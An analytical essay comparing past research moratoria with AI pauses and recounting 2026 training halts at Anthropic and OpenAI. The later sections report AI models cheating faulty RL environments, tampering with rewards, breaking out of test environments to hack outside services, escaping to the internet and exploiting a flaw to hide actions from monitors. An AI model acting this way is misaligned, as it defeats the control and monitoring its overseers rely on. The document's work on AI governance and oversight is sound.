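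The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the opposite case, that the policy increased funding and research worldwide by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to step in. Both claims could be true, since American research could fall below its expected level while the world total grew. Neither covers what happens after a restriction ends, because federal funding did not widen until 2009. A partial halt on AI that restricted one source of support would probably hold back leading AI companies less than universities, because the companies resemble the elite laboratories, with plenty of private money and offices in several countries.

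### How AI differs from the earlier cases

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks controls like those on nuclear technology could suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes great resources to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can track. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he would use the governance of genetic engineering as a model instead.

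Vermeer expects an AI moratorium to fail without agreement about the risks. He cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which even many of its signatories ignored. He says a shocking incident could change this if trusted organisations were ready to respond with rules. He thinks genetic engineers agreed about the risks in 1974, although several of them doubted at the time that the danger was real. The 1974 moratorium may have needed agreement only that a short delay was reasonable.

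In a forum comment, Josh Thorsteinson gives five reasons why a voluntary AI pause would be harder than the recombinant DNA moratorium:

- Molecular biologists were few and mostly American, while AI researchers are numerous and spread around the world.
- The moratorium did not stop the secret Soviet weapons programme.
- It lasted only months, and scientists expected to resume, whereas a useful AI pause would be longer and might have no set end.
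- The AI industry has already ignored one call for a pause.
- The rewards for building powerful AI are far greater.

The Soviet programme is a similarity between recombinant DNA and AI, since a secret AI project could also escape a voluntary pause. It also weakens Vermeer's claim that recombinant DNA had no military use, which he makes because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject. The ignored letter is evidence that a pause is difficult but does not explain why. The other three points are strong, but they all concern voluntary pauses, and a government could compel companies to stop.

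The table sets out the differences that bear most directly on timing.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear tests | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | A small research field | Teams on 21 federally funded studies | Three governments | A handful of companies, with more able to join as costs fall |
| Hold of public money | Strong in universities | Strong | Complete | Weak |
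| Commercial money at stake | Small but growing | Little | Little | Very large |
| What improved during the halt | Laboratory methods | Ideas for experiments | Bomb designs | Chips, software and data |
| Could outsiders see a breach? | Only in open laboratories | Partly, through grants | Easily above ground, poorly below it | Perhaps, by tracking chips and data centres |

**The number of developers** is a reason to start a pause early, but it also limits how long the pause can last. Thorsteinson counts everyone who does AI research, but Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes a handful of large companies driving the technology. The smaller group matters more for a cap on the largest training runs. That group will grow as training gets cheaper, so a pause of many years would eventually have to bind developers who could not have competed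 when it began. A similar problem arose on a small scale during the nuclear moratorium, when France tested its first bomb.

Because the US government funded gain-of-function research through grants, it could announce the pause and withhold new money the same day. Speed also mattered after Asilomar. NIH issued guidelines instead of binding regulations, partly because it feared that scientists' support for the voluntary rules would fade while they waited. AI companies depend far less on grants, so an enforced pause would probably need new laws or controls on chips. These take time to prepare, so waiting until the last moment is riskier. But governments could prepare them without pausing AI, so this favours early planning more than an early pause.

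Delay is more costly when commercial money is at stake, as the history of encryption illustrates. Until the 1970s the US government was almost the only user of strong encryption. Talks that began in 1979 led officials and academics to agree on a limited security review of new research, and the government also restricted exports. Then banks and online shops began to need encryption, American software companies lost sales abroad, and the agreement broke down. The government dropped most of its export controls within a few years of a critical 1996 report. Vermeer adds that determined foreign users had obtained strong encryption anyway.

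Those controls started early but still failed once a large industry wanted what they restricted. Vermeer also describes the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is hard to change. An early AI pause would face less commercial resistance than a late one, but its designers would know less about what to restrict.

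**Inputs** to AI would also deteriorate less during a halt than the inputs to nuclear testing did. The American test site in the Pacific decayed because it had no other use, whereas data centres could keep serving customers. Barnett calculates that if a ban raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 percent, ordinary progress could reverse the increase in about a decade. He also cites an estimate that better software halves the computation needed for a given result in computer vision every nine months. Together, the two trends would return the cost of training to its old level in about two years. Both the estimate and its extension to other kinds of AI are uncertain, but a pause that allowed software research would clearly weaken much sooner than one that stopped it.

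Breaches of an AI pause would be harder to detect than an atmospheric nuclear test. Vermeer points out that a bomb programme involves fissile material, missiles and explosions, while the end product of AI development is digital and easy to copy. Inspectors would have to monitor the computing equipment. This is easiest while dangerous training needs enormous data centres, so a pause would be easier to police if it began now than after costs had fallen. But an early pause that lasted for decades would also become harder to police. Barnett believes that enforcing it by then might take a worldwide police state, though he is unsure.

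Knowing about a breach is also not enough to prevent it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known what he was doing and had not stopped him. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, which may have deterred others but could not undo the experiment.

### The halts that never happened

Gene editing also shows how the choice of cases can mislead. Barnett lists it among lasting bans because many countries forbid editing embryos that will become babies. Herzog and Parson left it out of their study because nobody had put a worldwide halt into effect. Scientists had called for one in 2015, and others did so again after the first gene-edited babies were born in 2018, but many leading scientists disagreed with the second call.

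They also counted 18 proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering. By 2016, the only binding international result was a 2013 amendment covering ocean projects, made to a treaty that neither the United States nor Russia had joined. The proposals came early, when large projects were still remote, so it would be premature to call the other proposals failures.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing proposals might matter. Suppose 20 early calls lead to two moratoria, both of which last, while ten late calls lead to eight, of which four last. Among the moratoria that took effect, all of the early ones lasted but only half of the late ones did. Yet only 10 percent of early calls produced a lasting halt, compared with 40 percent of late calls. None of these studies includes the failed calls, so they can't establish whether early or late calls are more likely to produce a lasting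 halt.

The sample probably misses some successes too. Herzog and Parson chose widely debated moratoria that other scholars had described in detail, and Vermeer chose technologies that influential people were already comparing with AI. Paul Berg stopped his own tumour-virus experiment more than two years before the famous moratorium, but that decision would not have qualified by itself, and historians know about it because of what followed. A laboratory that quietly dropped a dangerous idea before anyone could carry it out would be the clearest case of an early halt, but also the least likely to leave a record.

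## The pauses AI companies made in 2026

The best-known call for an AI pause, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if developers did not act quickly. Developers carried on, and no government imposed a pause.

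In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the argument for a late pause. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now wants the industry to slow down, because current models are more dangerous and researchers can learn much more from them. By the time he published this in September 2026, Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, had each halted parts of their work.

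Anthropic had once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company withdrew this promise in February 2026, arguing that other developers might carry on while a more careful one stopped. By early April it had decided that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had dropped the promise just as it was becoming relevant, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a commitment to pause later. The company still halted parts of its work three times that year, but it was free to choose when and how much to stop.

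### What the two companies stopped

Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The tasks and the scoring software make up an RL environment. If the scoring is faulty, a model can learn to cheat.

| Company | Work halted | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its main RL environments | Faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them | About a month from April | Repair and recertify each faulty environment |
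| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Its agents hacked other companies, and a new model looked dangerous | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The same | More than two weeks, until 28 August | New security rules and more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability | Its models broke into real systems during tests | From July until some time in August | New rules for the outside testers |
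| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | The same | Several weeks, longer for some | A new automatic monitor, with manual review for some |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Find and repair ways for models to escape |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | None | At least six weeks from November | Better security and alignment, with a review in January |

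In every case, the company itself judged whether it had met the condition.

### Anthropic's freeze in April

The April freeze was the RL halt closest to an early pause, because Anthropic did not yet know of any break-ins by its models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its thinking.

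Engineers used the month to rebuild the checking system. They flagged more than a tenth of the environments and put them back into use only after fixing them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. These were the clearest exit conditions of any halt that year, and most teams had met them by early summer.

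The freeze probably addressed a real danger. As an experiment, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Models Anthropic had already released behaved much better in the same simulations. This is good evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous, but it can't show how many incidents the freeze prevented.

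But the spring effort missed the tests in which Claude models later broke into real systems. Anthropic had concentrated on training and on its own computers, and for tests of hacking ability, especially those run by outside firms, it mostly checked a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic guessed partly wrong about where harm would come from, and any developer that pauses before harm has occurred has to make the same kind of guess.

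### The summer halts

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided what could safely resume, one workload at a time.

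OpenAI described the wider pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second reason it gave for slowing down was that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. While some training was paused, the company moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, as Herzog and Parson would recommend for a risk-management halt.

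On 18 August OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with the largest run, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and a model may behave differently outside them.

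In the same statement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did have the hacking ability the company had feared. The run that had restarted four days earlier was meant to produce future versions of Astra, so OpenAI was relying on its new safeguards to protect against a real danger. Biologists also relied on precautions when they ended the recombinant DNA moratorium, but they kept the most dangerous experiments on hold, whereas OpenAI held back only some small experimental runs.

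Anthropic's summer halts followed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had already stopped hacking tests that could reach the internet when it announced the first three cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By the end of August, these tests had resumed under new rules. Before each test, testers had to check that the model could not get online, unless the test required internet access, and they had to monitor the model as it worked. Most RL training had also restarted. Anthropic used the announcement to renew its call for the whole industry to slow down, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

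All of these halts came after the first harm. But Amodei considers the damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal and worries much more about what a more capable group of agents could do. In his view, then, the summer halts came before the main danger.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI had to stop again 23 days after restarting its largest run. In August it had described network controls that were supposed to keep a single breach from giving a model internet access. In September a configuration error, rather than a breach, gave a research model limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

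During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder route.

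Outside checks lagged behind. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company published its own account of the restart a day later, three weeks after training had resumed. If rivals had paused alongside OpenAI, they would have needed to know about the restart much sooner. By comparison, the Soviet Union gave a day's notice before it resumed nuclear tests.

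OpenAI's second pause covered more work than its two-week pause in the summer, so the first pause evidently did not make the company unwilling to pause again. That fits Katja Grace's view that one pause makes the next easier. But each pause followed an incident, and a company that expects to restart within weeks gives up much less than one that may have to stop for years.

### Anthropic's delay before its next model

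On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

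This halt came early for the next model, before its training had begun. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic delayed the start of training from November to January 2027 and would delay it again if security and safety had not improved enough by then. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from training and other model teams, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

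Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. But he thinks the field needs at least an extra year before models reach critical levels of capability, and six weeks is about a ninth of that. One company could hardly delay for the rest of that year alone without falling behind.

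Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research if the company judges it safe for internal use. Amodei hopes this will lead to a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

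If a developer finishes a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would leave its capability researchers without their newest model for about an eighth of the time. A 60- to 90-day wait would raise that to between half and three-quarters, though they could still use the previous model. Because developers would pause after each model, such a rule would also avoid a single long halt that ends all at once.

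### Why these halts can't show whether a pause causes a jump

Effective compute would grow by about 13 percent during a two-week halt to training, at the growth rates used earlier for software and chips. Epoch AI is so uncertain about the speed of software progress that the figure could be anywhere from 6 to 20 percent. Even a 20 percent increase would not produce a jump that anyone could distinguish from normal differences between models.

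Over six weeks, improvements in methods would add up to a gain of about 45 percent. If Anthropic could use all of that gain in its next model, it would immediately make up all but about one of the six weeks. The real setback should be larger, because many of the staff who would have improved its methods are working on safety instead. In the notes to his essay, Amodei says that continuing small-scale research will make up for part of the delay but far from all of it.

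A change of a few days or weeks would be nearly impossible to see in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. The best score rises only when somebody releases a better model, and such releases are irregular. Any effects of a pause would also take time to appear. On 1 September, days after restarting the training of later versions, OpenAI announced that it would release Astra soon. A high score for Astra would be little evidence of what happens after a pause, because OpenAI had done most of that model's training earlier.

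Even a perfect index could not settle the overhang objection, because that objection concerns a pause across the whole industry. While OpenAI's training was paused, chipmakers still had other customers and competitors kept improving their models. If every company paused, none could learn from rivals that were still training.

The restarts provide some evidence about pent-up work, which came back gradually, as virus research did when each project needed approval. OpenAI approved its workloads one at a time, and in mid-August many were still waiting to move to more secure systems. At the end of August, Anthropic still had some environments waiting for manual review. A count of training runs before and after each halt would show the pace of the return more clearly, but neither company included one in its announcements.

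Safeguards also increased the computation needed for the resumed work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required extra computation equal to roughly 20 percent of the model use it monitored. The estimate varied considerably from one kind of work to another, so it does not mean that all training slowed by a fifth. If a company pauses to add safeguards and then keeps them, the safeguards offset part of any overhang.

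### The calls for a coordinated slowdown

In June 2026, before the summer incidents, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely based on treaties that limited nuclear missiles. The leading developers would all have to take part and prove that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with no brake pedal and said people might want a brake "at some point in the future".

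In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They were asking for a way to slow the research later. Fist, Khan and colleagues agreed in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there was evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

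In September Amodei asked for an immediate slowdown. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed first giving independent evaluators almost the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the rate of progress and eventually try to include authoritarian governments.

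If Amodei's forecast is right, there is little time for the later steps. He accepts that laws take a long time and that some cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the call and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that he had told employees he was open to slowing down but doubted that competitors would coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and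 that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, which happened while companies were testing their models.

In November Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it as well as before releasing it, and wanted officials to be able to block training that failed safety standards. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. Their limits would depend on what a model can do, so developers could reach them at any speed, whereas Amodei's waiting period would slow developers down.

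### Objections to the slowdown

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But his administration accepted some of what Amodei wanted. By November it had backed a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to let in independent evaluators, and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures could help people notice danger sooner, but they do not require anyone to stop.

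China objected for a different reason. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had combined his proposed slowdown with tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, to keep China from overtaking the United States in the meantime. Those restrictions make a slowdown easier for Americans to accept but harder for China to join. The 1958 halt to nuclear tests had the same problem with the Soviet Union.

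Other critics doubted Amodei's motives or his right to set the pace. Commenting on Anthropic's June proposal, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he thought Amodei really wanted to keep going at full speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The November delay is some evidence against Giansiracusa's suspicion, since it required a real sacrifice, but it does not resolve Karpf's objection, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide whether to extend it.

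Some people thought the proposals were far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that, after the November essay, Representative Greg Casar promoted a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He thought that authoritarian states might develop it first, that it would bring great benefits, and that people could build it safely.

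In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The answer would separate Amodei's fear of losing the race from his belief that AI can be safe. Zvi also complained that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving evaluators less access than they had promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but Zvi saw no explanation of how the company would find that out in time.
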